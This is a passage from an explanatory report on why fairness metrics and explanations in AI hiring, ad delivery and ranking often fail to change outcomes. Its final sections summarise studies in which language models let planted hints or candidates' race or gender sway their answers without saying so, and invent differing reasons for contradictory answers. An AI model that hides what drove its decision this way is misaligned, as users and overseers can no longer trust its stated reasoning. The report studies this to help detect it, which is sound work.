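Both could happen at the fictional employer. In one version, the personnel director suspects that the selection-rate ratio is bad, tells the engineers to leave the metric off, and keeps the feature in the brochure. In the other, a client wants a bias report, the lawyers worry about creating evidence for a lawsuit, the recruiters need to fill posts by Friday, and the engineers are waiting for someone to say which groups to compare. Nobody refuses to run the metric, but it never runs. The software's logs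 would look the same in both versions. An offer from another team to do all the work might tell them apart, because the employer would probably accept in the second version and find a reason to refuse in the first.

Interviews are better at detecting muddling through than faking, because a manager who is misleading clients also has reason to mislead a researcher. The interviews with outsiders help, but they can't reveal what the outsiders don't know.

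Horneber (2025), in *Understanding the Implementation of Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Organizations*, applied the theory to responsible AI, the industry's term for work on fairness, explainability, privacy and safety. He reviewed earlier research and concluded that policy–practice and means–ends decoupling can both explain why so much of this work has little effect. He also found that practitioners can advance the work or hold it back. The review interprets other people's findings, so it shows that the theory fits the AI case but does not test it against a rival explanation.

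### How common fairness testing is

Surveys give only a rough idea of how often companies test for fairness. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) asked practitioners whether their organization had a defined process for dealing with fairness. Of the 31 who answered, five said yes, 15 said no and 11 weren't sure. The uncertain answers matter because a process is unlikely to govern the work of a practitioner who has never heard of it.

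Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, surveyed 303 people in product management about generative AI. Product managers decide what a product team works on and prepare the product for release. Of the eight responsible AI actions listed, protecting private data was the most common, at 46.9%. Fewer respondents said they had tested for fairness or bias (30.0%) or audited a generative AI tool (25.4%), and 19.8% said they had taken none of the eight actions.

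The 30% figure could be too low or too high. Nearly a quarter of the respondents worked in product marketing and may have had no reason to test a model that a colleague had already tested. But someone who ran a single test counts the same as someone who tests every release. The two surveys also can't show a trend, because they recruited different kinds of people and asked about different things.

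*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest source on how practice has changed, reviewing 161 studies published from 2019 to August 2025. In the early studies, many practitioners had never tested a model for fairness. Those who had were often reacting to a public scandal or acting on their own initiative, and some found biases by accident. Studies published since 2023 more often describe established in-house procedures and practitioners who regularly use toolkits such as Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360.

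Support for the work has not kept up. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. A few studies of regulated fields, including finance, healthcare and human resources, found that organizations often made fairness testing a formal requirement but rarely provided systematic support or people with the right expertise. This closely matches what Meyer and Rowan described, and it occurs where the law would seem to give organizations the strongest reason to test.

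The growth is probably real, but the review may exaggerate it. Later researchers could interview people with titles such as "responsible AI engineer", which were rare in 2019, and those people report more testing. One study in the review avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. They saw a shift toward treating AI ethics as important, but this is evidence about attitudes, not about how much testing is done. The review is also less independent than its size suggests, though it still reports many failures. Five of its nine authors work at Microsoft, where Fairlearn began, and its first two authors each led one of the main studies of how developers use toolkits.

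The review can show very little about the effects of fairness testing. Its evidence includes 106 interview studies and 28 surveys, but only two controlled experiments. Researchers can learn from an interview that a team runs a bias test before every release, but not what the team would have released without the test. To find that out, they need a comparison, such as similar teams with and without the tool. The review covered only studies involving industry practitioners, so it may have left out relevant experiments on students or other volunteers. Its evidence supports the claim that testing has become more routine at the companies researchers can reach, most of them Western, but not that the tests made models fairer.

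### No data, no owner, no time

Missing data is the most basic obstacle to switching on a fairness metric. An employer cannot calculate a selection-rate ratio without knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Deng, Balayn and colleagues report that collecting demographic data is restricted in many companies, and that its use is further limited in finance. In Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues' study, a data scientist in Sweden pointed out that datasets there don't usually record race.

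Sometimes the data exist but another organization holds them. Suppose the fictional employer bought its screening model from a vendor. The vendor has the software to compute the ratio, and the employer has the applicants' records. Neither can run the test unless their contract allows one to share what it has with the other. This problem is likely to grow as companies build AI products from other companies' models and services.

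Employers can also use missing data as an excuse for not testing. An employer could invite applicants to state their group and keep the answers from recruiters. The resulting ratio would cover only the people who answered, but it would be better than nothing. An employer that has never considered asking probably has another reason for not testing.

Even with the data, someone has to be responsible for running the test. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali et al., 2023) is based on 25 interviews, mostly with people whose job was to bring ethics into technology companies' products. These ethics workers said that colleagues usually agreed with them in principle, but that product managers, who controlled time and money, held the real power. But the product managers in Smith, Luka and colleagues' study saw themselves as applying standards that leaders had set, and some assumed that other teams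 had already dealt with the ethics. One described "just trusting my colleagues have already approved this".

Together, the two studies suggest how a test can end up with nobody responsible for it. The ethics worker waits for the product manager, who waits for senior leaders or assumes that the ethics team has already checked. The studies covered different people and mostly different kinds of AI, so they don't prove that this happened at any one company. But a director in Ali and colleagues' study was similarly confident. He said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team because launches went through review and ethical problems rarely surfaced. Academics had publicly criticized that company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

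Reorganizations make ownership harder to maintain. One intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what earlier projects had tried. Ethics workers seldom had the authority to require anything, so they depended on personal relationships, which each reorganization disrupted. They put their effort into receptive teams and sometimes gave up on indifferent ones. If the receptive teams were already more careful, the tests were going to the teams that needed them least.

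The third obstacle is time. Product teams told the ethics workers that they had to launch, and many teams consulted the workers only after training the model, when changes were expensive. Product managers said that promotions depended on releasing products. In Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues' survey, 14 of 24 practitioners agreed that they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. The 2026 review found the pressure worse in startups, which are focused on surviving and have little capacity for a bias assessment that nobody has requested.

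Smith, Luka and colleagues also asked product managers what made responsible use of generative AI difficult. About 77% cited a lack of clarity about what responsibility looks like, 46% a lack of resources or tools, 39% a lack of training and 37% a lack of incentives. Bundling a fairness feature into a platform helps with the lack of tools, but not with the lack of other resources, clarity, training or incentives. The list did not include missing demographic data, so we can't tell from the survey how that compares.

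Responsible AI practices were more common where respondents reported committed leaders, stated principles or a company policy. The paper's claim that these conditions made some practices up to 14 times more likely is based on an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference when read as a ratio of probabilities. The figure is for adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. If 5% of respondents without a policy did such testing, an odds ratio of 14.4 would imply that about 43% of those with one did, or nearly nine times as many. The policy may not have caused the testing, though, because the same respondents reported both, and a company that cares about safety is likely to have both.

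### What developers do with the tools

Some developers do start using the tools, and researchers in two studies observed what they did next. In the first, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues recruited practitioners who had faced fairness problems at work but had never used a fairness toolkit. Eleven of them built a model to decide which Portuguese secondary school students needed extra tutoring. They then explored Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, chose one, and tried to use it while thinking aloud.

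Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive characteristic. Seven of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such characteristics, without considering that other inputs might stand in for them. The fictional employer shows why this fails. Its model was not given anyone's group, yet group B still fared worse because of gaps in employment. If the engineers had also deleted the group labels from the company's records, they could not have measured the disparity.

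The toolkits influenced the problem participants set out to solve. Seven participants first designed models that predicted a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to sorting students into categories because the toolkits supported that better. Most participants then copied code straight from the tutorials, and only one tried to reason through what the choice of metric or sensitive characteristic would mean. Copying example code is normal in programming, and the participants had limited time. But a tutorial's metric suits the tutorial's problem, and the copied code will produce a number even if that metric doesn't suit the new problem.

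In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing what a toolkit changes. They gave 30 practitioners a healthcare dataset and asked them to investigate whether a model could predict which patients would return to hospital. Twenty had used a fairness toolkit before. The other ten did the task without one, took a toolkit tutorial, and then did a similar task on the use of medical services.

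Before the tutorial, the newcomers did not think on their own about whether their model's results were fair. Afterward, they discussed possible unfairness, compared metrics and considered ways to reduce disparities. This is evidence that a toolkit can prompt people to think about fairness, but the interviewers had also just spent an hour or more asking about harm. One newcomer said the discussion had changed their view more than the toolkit had. A comparison group that had the same discussion without the tutorial would have helped separate the effects of the toolkit and the discussion.

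Twelve of the 30 practitioners used the toolkit uncritically. They ran every metric it offered without considering what each one meant, or declared a model satisfactory once certain metrics, often chosen arbitrarily, reached particular values. Six of the ten newcomers did this, compared with two of the 11 most experienced practitioners. Knowledge may explain the difference, although people who understand fairness well may just be more likely to keep working on it. The participants were unpaid volunteers, some recruited from the toolkits' own online communities, so uncritical use may be more common among developers in general.

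These practitioners had switched the feature on and looked at its output without understanding it. The fictional employer's 0.70 is useful only to someone who knows that it compares selection rates and ignores qualifications. A log showing that an engineer opened the dashboard would not show whether they understood this, or whether they had looked at eleven metrics and reported the best one.

### From a number to a decision

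When ethics workers in Ali and colleagues' study introduced engineers to fairness toolkits, the engineers wanted a target. One participant recalled them asking, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" An engineer deciding whether to delay a release needs a rule, and a dashboard of metrics does not provide one, though in some cases the question may also reflect a checkbox mentality. A bad number may lead to no action if nobody has set a threshold, but an arbitrary threshold may lead the team to stop thinking about fairness once the model passes.

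Ethics findings also competed with numbers that affected people's pay and promotion. Technology companies often judge teams by a few main targets, such as revenue or monthly users. One intern worked at a company that depended on keeping users engaged. To justify any measure that would slow users down, his team had to show that the company would lose more money without it. He never saw evidence that strong while he was there. The company did not require comparable proof that an increase in engagement was harmless.

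Raising a problem late in development could also be risky for whoever raised it. One participant had started the AI ethics work at his company but left because he expected to have to stop a launch and saw no protection for anyone who did. In these conditions, a person might understand the 0.70 and still say nothing about it.

Organizations do not always act on outside experts' advice either. Ali and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were not implemented. That is a share of auditors rather than of recommendations, so it would include an auditor who had one suggestion rejected and twenty accepted. Some of the rejected suggestions may also have been bad.

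The ethics workers had some successes. Teams that consulted them while a product was still an idea could adopt their suggestions without delaying anything. One participant avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and instead offered to help make a better product, which in her experience everyone could support. That approach works only where the fairer product is also better by the company's own measures.

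These accounts come mainly from people whose job was to promote ethics, and they may underestimate the good reasons that product teams had for saying no. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined to take part because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. It is hard to know which way this biased the results, because people with a grievance may be more willing to talk but those with the worst experiences may be the least free to do so.

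### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, tries to make employers take the first steps of measuring fairness and publishing the results. It covers software that scores or classifies candidates for jobs or promotions and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates in advance. The summary reports selection-rate ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. This law does not stop an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.70 from continuing to use the tool.

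In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, since those that don't use a covered tool have nothing to publish. But employers decide for themselves whether their software "substantially" assists a decision, and one whose recruiters make the final choice may conclude that the law doesn't apply. An employer that expects an embarrassing ratio has more reason to reach that conclusion. Because employers have this discretion, an outsider cannot tell whether a missing report is a violation, which is what the study's title refers to.

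A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller's office examined the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, but the auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints, yet three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools to the city's information line never reached it. Few applicants are in a position to complain, because if an employer leaves out the notice, a rejected applicant may never learn that software scored them.

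## When a fairness feature runs but outcomes do not improve

Even perfect enforcement of New York City's bias-audit law might not increase hiring from disadvantaged groups. An employer can run its fairness metric on every model, read the results, retrain the models that fail, and still hire much as it did before. This is called means–ends decoupling, and one theory predicts that stricter enforcement can make things worse.

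### Why strict compliance can defeat its purpose

The theory comes from research on sustainability standards, the voluntary rules behind labels for products such as fair-trade coffee and responsibly caught fish. *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) considers fields where outsiders struggle to observe what adopters of a standard do, trace effects to causes and measure results. Adopters can easily fake compliance in such fields, so the organizations that set a standard write specific rules that apply to everyone, back them with rewards and inspections, and teach all adopters the same best practices.

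Those measures make it harder to adopt a standard only for show, but Wijen argues that their rigidity can keep the standard from reaching its goal. Social and environmental problems have many connected causes, and a rule that deals with one may worsen another. Many standards ban child labor outright, but farmers told critics of Fairtrade that enforcing the ban could cut a poor family's income and so reduce the children's chances of going to school. Uniform rules also fit some places badly. For example, a fixed fishing quota can backfire because fish populations move. Rigid rules may also prevent a producer from using a better way to reach the goal.

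Standard setters therefore face a trade-off. Some adopters will fake compliance if the rules are loosened, but tighter rules may lead adopters to comply faithfully without achieving what the rules are for. In the running example, the release gate's threshold of 0.80 is hard to fake, but the employer can still pass by leveling down, that is, by rejecting more people from group A.

Wijen's article is a theoretical argument with illustrations, and there is some evidence against it. In Aravind and Christmann's study of ISO 14001, faithful compliance was associated with better results, though that standard leaves more room for judgment than a ban or a quota does. Wijen also expects a smaller trade-off between compliance and results where results are easy to see. In athletics, for example, strict doping tests need not undermine fair play. Hiring is somewhere in between, because selection rates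 are easy to count but hard to explain.

Wijen suggests working through a rule's side effects before imposing it, encouraging adopters to share its goal, and combining a few universal principles with variants for different settings. To apply some of this to its gate, the employer could require that the number of people selected not fall, which would rule out leveling down. It could also write a separate rule for jobs with few applicants, where one or two decisions can change the ratio sharply. It would be harder to write a rule that makes engineers care about the gate's purpose.

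### The charity that counted toilets

*Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?* (Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen, 2024) describes an aid organization whose staff faithfully followed a measurement rule that displaced their mission. The organization, called TDO in the paper, worked on energy, food, water and poverty in Southeast Asia. Donors wanted to know that it managed their money well, so its UK head office introduced "beneficiary statistics", a standard way of counting the people it helped.

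The Asia office reorganized its work around the count. Staff had been good at small pilot projects designed for local conditions, but now they repeated existing projects to gain what an outside evaluation called a "few thousand additional beneficiaries". They avoided advocacy because its beneficiaries were hard to count and its effects usually came too late for the planning period. In health work, they counted toilets. The number of toilets rose, but there was hardly any evidence that local people became healthier. "In the books it's a success story. But for us it's a failure", the director for Asian operations said.

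The staff's own choices clearly show the displacement, although this is a single organization and a lack of evidence for better health does not prove that health stayed the same. An employer that judged its ethics team by the number of models tested could likewise expect the team to test many simple models and put off the résumé screener that takes a month to examine.

Ramoglou and colleagues disagree with the usual explanation that outside pressure forces organizations to take such measures seriously. They argue that policymakers often promote a measure while silently expecting people to adopt it only for show, and that some recipients do not realize this. They had already used this interpretation in the title of a 2018 conference paper, *The accidental implementation of an institutional ritual*. If they are right, some policy–practice decoupling is useful because it protects good work from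 a bad metric.

They limit this argument to accounting and auditing measures and exclude ethical commitments such as respect for people. Fairness metrics are hard to classify this way, because the commitment behind them is ethical but the ratio itself is a count. An employer could reasonably keep the commitment and distrust the ratio, as long as it had another way to find out whether applicants were better off.

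### The metric does not capture the harm

A metric can improve while the harm it is meant to measure continues. The best-documented example is Meta's advertising system. It had to meet numerical targets, and outsiders later tested it. Advertisers choose who may see an ad, but Meta's software selects who does, partly by predicting who will click. An ad aimed at everyone can therefore reach mostly one group.

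In 2022, Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in the delivery of housing ads. It agreed to build the Variance Reduction System, which adjusts an ad's bids for each user's attention so that the people who see the ad more closely resemble those eligible to see it. Meta later voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads.

"Variance" here is roughly the share of an ad's impressions (the times it appears to someone) that would have to move between groups for the audience that saw the ad to match the eligible audience. Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, but men get 40% of the impressions and women get 60%. The variance is half the sum of the two differences, or (10 + 10) / 2 = 10%. The settlement required a variance of no more than 10% by gender in 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 impressions, and by estimated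 race in 81% of them.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that this target counts impressions rather than people. An apartment ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has zero variance by gender, even though only one woman has seen it. The target also allows leveling down, because it doesn't stop the total audience from shrinking.

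Imana and colleagues tested the system in practice by running the same ads with and without it. They switched it on by labeling an ad as housing. The ads were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, and each ran for a day on a budget of $20. Audiences came from North Carolina voter records, balanced by race and gender. Repeating the tests on three audiences produced 36 pairs, 18 for race and 18 for gender.

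The system did what the settlement required. In all 18 pairs, variance by race was above 10% without it and below 10% with it. Variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs, so there was less to correct. But with the system on, the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. Leveling down was clearest for the hair-product ad, which Imana and colleagues expected to go disproportionately to Black women. In four of its six comparisons, both groups saw less of the ad.

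This loss was avoidable. Imana and colleagues also split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In the great majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than a single $20 campaign under Meta's system. Most advertisers can't do this because they don't know the demographics of their audience, but Meta already estimates users' race and could split budgets for them.

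The voluntary extension to employment and credit ads appears to have been weaker. With the system off, 60–65% of the people who saw the hair-product ad were Black. That share fell to 43–44% when the researchers labeled the ad as housing, but only to 55–60% when they labeled it as employment or credit. Variance for those two labels stayed above 10%. The comparison used only one ad and three audiences, but the result fits the expectation that a company does less where nobody has set a target.

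The findings on reach and cost are firmer than those on variance. Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average delivery of ads with the system on, which assumes the system works. The paired ads also had to use different audiences, so they faced different competition from other advertisers. Even so, the official reviewer was less able to notice the side effects. Meta proposes and pays the reviewer, who recalculates variance from summary data that Meta supplies and receives no information on costs.

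Whether this counts as means–ends decoupling depends on the goal. Meta's system largely achieved a balanced audience for housing ads, but it worked against the goal of having more people learn about housing. The fictional employer has a related problem. People who never see its job ad are not among its 10,000 applicants, so the employer could learn nothing about them even from a selection-rate ratio of 1.00.

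### The test data differ from live data

A fairness result describes the people in the test data. Suppose the employer's model selects 40% of applicants with experience in the trade and 10% of those without it, regardless of group. If half of each group in the test data has experience, the model selects 25% of each group, and the ratio of their selection rates is a perfect 1.00.

The employer then advertises on a new job site, and only 30% of the group B applicants have experience. The model now selects 19% of group B (0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 10%), compared with 25% of group A, so the ratio falls to 0.76 even though nobody changed the model. An employer that tests once a year might not notice for months.

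A language model's instructions can also differ between testing and live use. Earlier studies had found that a sentence telling the model not to discriminate nearly eliminated bias in simple hiring tests. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) checked whether such an instruction still worked when the prompt included the kind of information a real employer might provide. They gave several models the same résumés under names that signaled different races and genders, and asked whether to interview each candidate.

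In the simple version of the test, four different anti-bias instructions kept the gaps close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and description of its culture, taken from public careers pages. In some tests they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, even with the anti-bias instructions still in the prompt. The racial gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11.

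The gaps consistently favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The company descriptions included language about diversity, but the gaps persisted when the researchers removed it from Meta's description. An employer that checked only whether its model disadvantaged Black or female candidates would have missed these gaps.

Small changes in the instructions had large and unpredictable effects. With Meta's description, three leading commercial models showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gaps, but they returned when the instructions also included a requirement for the top 10%. The written reasoning did not reveal the bias. In one test of Claude 4 Sonnet, the decision on 63 résumés flipped when only the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, and the model never mentioned either as a reason.

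Removing names would not have solved the problem. When Karvonen and Marks replaced names with membership in a college's alumni group, models favored candidates linked to historically Black colleges. A college affiliation can suggest other things about a candidate, such as where they lived, so this test alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

A different kind of mitigation worked more reliably. Language models represent text internally as long lists of numbers called activations. Karvonen and Marks compared the average activations for texts signaling Black and White candidates, and used the difference to find a direction associated with race. They then set every résumé's value along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages were 4 and −2, for example, every résumé would get 1. They did the same for gender.

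This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1, including the test with college groups. Scores on a general knowledge exam fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents a commercial model would need the vendor to apply it.

These were still simulations. Most of the prompts had no detailed job description, and the study compared only two racial groups and two genders. Developers have also replaced the models it used, so the gaps may be larger or smaller in current ones. Whatever their exact size, an employer should test the complete instructions it uses in live hiring, and test again when someone edits them.

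### A good average hides a bad subgroup

Even a test on the right data can miss a disparity if it combines too many people into one number. The employer's retrained model had a ratio of 0.82 between groups A and B. Suppose each group contains 2,500 men and 2,500 women, with these results:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men selected | 600 (24%) | 700 (28%) | 1,300 (26%) |
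| Women selected | 800 (32%) | 450 (18%) | 1,250 (25%) |
| All selected | 1,400 (28%) | 1,150 (23%) | 2,550 (25.5%) |

The model passes the 0.80 benchmark by group (0.82) and by sex (25 / 26 = 0.96), but it selects 18% of women in group B and 32% of women in group A, a ratio of 0.56. An engineer who looked only at the two overall ratios would approve the model. The same thing can happen across jobs if group B does well in warehouse applications and badly in office ones.

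Meta's settlement has a version of this problem because each ad counts equally toward the target, however many people see it. The rule on race lets 19% of ads miss the 10% limit. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using public data on almost 33,000 political ads, where the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of the 1.3 billion impressions. Meta could therefore meet the target while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues did not find that Meta had done this, but they recommended separate targets for small and large ads to make it harder.

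Some subgroups are too small to check reliably. If only 20 women from group B apply for a job, one decision changes their selection rate by 5 percentage points, and a ratio below 0.80 may be due to chance. The employer can combine several months of data for the same job, or read the individual applications when the numbers are too small.

### Recruiters change the result

The model's output is often not the final decision. Suppose the employer now uses its tool only to draw up a shortlist, and recruiters choose whom to interview from it. The tool shortlists 1,500 people from group A and 1,200 from group B, a ratio of exactly 0.80. The recruiters interview 1,000 people from group A and 700 from group B.

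| Stage | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants shortlisted | 1,500 of 5,000 (30%) | 1,200 of 5,000 (24%) | 0.80 |
| Shortlisted people interviewed | 1,000 of 1,500 (66.7%) | 700 of 1,200 (58.3%) | 0.875 |
| Applicants interviewed | 1,000 of 5,000 (20%) | 700 of 5,000 (14%) | 0.70 |

Both stages meet the 0.80 benchmark, but the whole process falls short because its ratio is the product of the ratios at each stage (0.80 × 0.875 = 0.70). Moderate disparities therefore compound into a large one when they all disadvantage the same group. Imana and colleagues cite a more general result by Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento, who showed that a system built from fair components is not necessarily fair.

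The final ratio is the same as it was with the original model. One possible reason is that recruiters can still see a gap on a résumé and hold it against the applicant, even though the retrained tool ignores months out of work. Recruiters may also set a higher bar than the tool's passing score of 60. A busy recruiter might start with the people who scored above 80 and never get to the rest. If most of the shortlisted people from group B scored in the 60s, few of them would get an interview.

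Recruiters can also correct a disparity. If they had interviewed 900 people from each group, the final rates would both be 18%. An uneven interview rate does not prove bias, since the recruiters may have found relevant differences that the tool missed. The employer would see how the recruiters affected the disparity only by computing the ratio again after the interviews and after the job offers. It could then examine how the recruiters choose, which is likely to be more useful than sending them straight to diversity training, because such training has had weak results.

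### A ranking change that worked

LinkedIn had a clear success with mitigation in 2018. Its Recruiter product shows companies a ranked list of candidates who match their search, using a model that estimated how likely each candidate was to lead to a successful hire. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how LinkedIn adjusted the list so that its gender mix matched that of everyone who met the search criteria.

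The software fills the list one place at a time. If 40% of the qualified candidates are women and 60% are men, the first five places must include two women and three men, and the first ten must include four women and six men. At each place, the software checks whether either gender is about to fall below its minimum. If so, it adds the highest-scoring candidate of that gender. Otherwise, it adds the highest-scoring candidate from any gender that has not reached its maximum.

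LinkedIn tested the adjusted rankings for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of users, randomly assigning half of them to see the new results. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. In the top 100 results, the less represented gender's typical share rose from about 77% of its target to about 99%, based on converting the paper's logarithmic measure to ordinary proportions. The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and that candidates accepted did not change significantly. LinkedIn then introduced the new ranking for all Recruiter users worldwide.

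The design avoided several common failures. It applied to live searches, so there was no separate test population to go out of date. It checked the gender mix all the way down the list, so women at the bottom could not make up for their absence at the top. It ran last, after steps such as removing people who already worked for the recruiter's company, so no later step could undo it.

The experiment is strong evidence that LinkedIn changed what recruiters saw, but recruiters still chose whom to contact, so they could undo the change. The message totals show that the change did not hurt LinkedIn's business, but not whether women received more messages. The test did not measure interviews or hires, so it is much weaker evidence that the change affected who got a job. The target also depends on the search criteria. If a recruiter asks for ten years of unbroken experience and this excludes more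 women than men, the list will reproduce the imbalance among those who remain.

The 2018 test is also too old to describe LinkedIn's current rankings, and it covered only gender. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) independently audited more recent rankings for both gender and race. They collected search results for a wide range of occupations but had to infer the gender and race of the people listed, which is less reliable than asking them.

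## When explanations are shown but decisions do not change

LinkedIn's software directly changed the list of candidates. An explanation doesn't change a model's output, so it can affect an outcome only if someone reads it and responds. At the fictional employer, an explanation might show that months out of work lowered an applicant's score by 8 points. An engineer who saw this might remove the input and retrain the model. A recruiter might decide the gap is irrelevant to the job and offer an interview anyway. The applicant might show that the employer's record is wrong, or practice for the skills test and apply again.

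An explanation can help one of these people without helping the others. For example, engineers liking a tool is no evidence that it helps applicants.

### Engineers as the main readers

When companies began using explanations, the readers were mostly their own machine learning engineers. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from about 30 organizations, and about 30 of those people discussed how their organizations already used explanations. Feature attribution was the most common method. Loan officers and content moderators also used explanations, but organizations seldom showed explanations to the people a model affected.

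Attributions often conflicted with what experts believed, partly because models had picked up misleading correlations. Some explanations took too long to compute, and others might have revealed private data. Executives saw explainability as a way to meet their organization's AI principles. Bhatt and colleagues noted that it sometimes became a checkbox.

An engineer who uses an attribution to fix a model has acted on it, and applicants may benefit without ever seeing it. But the engineer has to read it correctly. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues planted problems in a dataset and watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company look for them. The model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. For one problem, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which made the predictions jump at 38. Participants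 had charts from either SHAP or InterpretML. InterpretML's models are simple enough to plot one input at a time.

Only four of the 11 participants noticed the problem with age. Participants found 2.5 of the six problems on average, yet rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant said of the jump at 38, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

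Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. About two-thirds of all respondents rated it favorably. More experienced data scientists were harder to mislead.

Everyone in these studies had charts, so the results can't show whether people would have done better or worse without them. The results also reflect the tools and training of 2020. Engineers who work with language models now have another kind of explanation, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and newer studies have tested whether it can be trusted.

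### Faithfulness and stated reasoning

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output. The rearranged charts were deliberately unfaithful. An unfaithful explanation can still sound sensible. If the employer's model rejected someone because of an employment gap but the explanation cited "limited customer experience", a recruiter might see nothing wrong.

Researchers can't easily inspect a language model's internal process, so they often test its stated reasoning by planting a hint. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably changed its answer, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint.

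In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 publicly downloadable models, using 498 questions and six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the least faithful model acknowledged it 39.7% of the time and the most faithful 89.9%. Acknowledgment rates depended more on the model's developer and training method than on its size. Models acknowledged hints that appealed to the user's opinion only 53.9% of the time. This matters for hiring, because a recruiter may tell the model which candidate they prefer before asking for its assessment.

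Young also reports that Chen and colleagues, in an earlier test with the same types of hint, found acknowledgment rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. All of these percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgment. When Young applied three ways of judging this to the same 10,276 answers, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

What a user learns also depends on which text the product displays. Many models produce a long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer:

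| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A user who saw only the answer would have learned about the hint in about a third of cases. An engineer who could read the thinking text would have learned about it much more often. However, the study counted keywords, and text can mention a hint without disclosing that it affected the answer.

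Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to contradictory questions and justifies it differently each time. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether Ana has more experience than Ben, and yes again when asked whether Ben has more than Ana. If it counts years of work the first time and number of jobs the second, it may be producing reasons to fit the answer. Models trained to reason at length were generally more faithful, but not entirely faithful.

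Incomplete reasoning can still help catch problems. If a model writes that it marked a candidate down for being a woman, the engineer has found something to fix. The engineer learns much less when the reasoning doesn't mention sex, because a model can leave out what swayed it, as in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests. Changing that detail, running the model again and comparing the decisions is safer than relying on the explanation.

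### What operators do with an explanation

An operator is someone, such as a recruiter, who uses a model's output to make a decision. Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help operators make better decisions.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. In each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but some people also saw the model's formula, including how many dollars it added for each bathroom. This explanation was completely faithful because the formula was the model.

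People who saw a model's simple, two-input formula were better at guessing its predictions about apartments than people who used an eight-input model without seeing a formula. But they didn't follow their model's predictions more closely. Both groups would have been more accurate on typical apartments if they had followed the model more closely.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model overvalued it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Seeing the formula seems to have distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, a note pointing out the unusual layout almost eliminated the difference.

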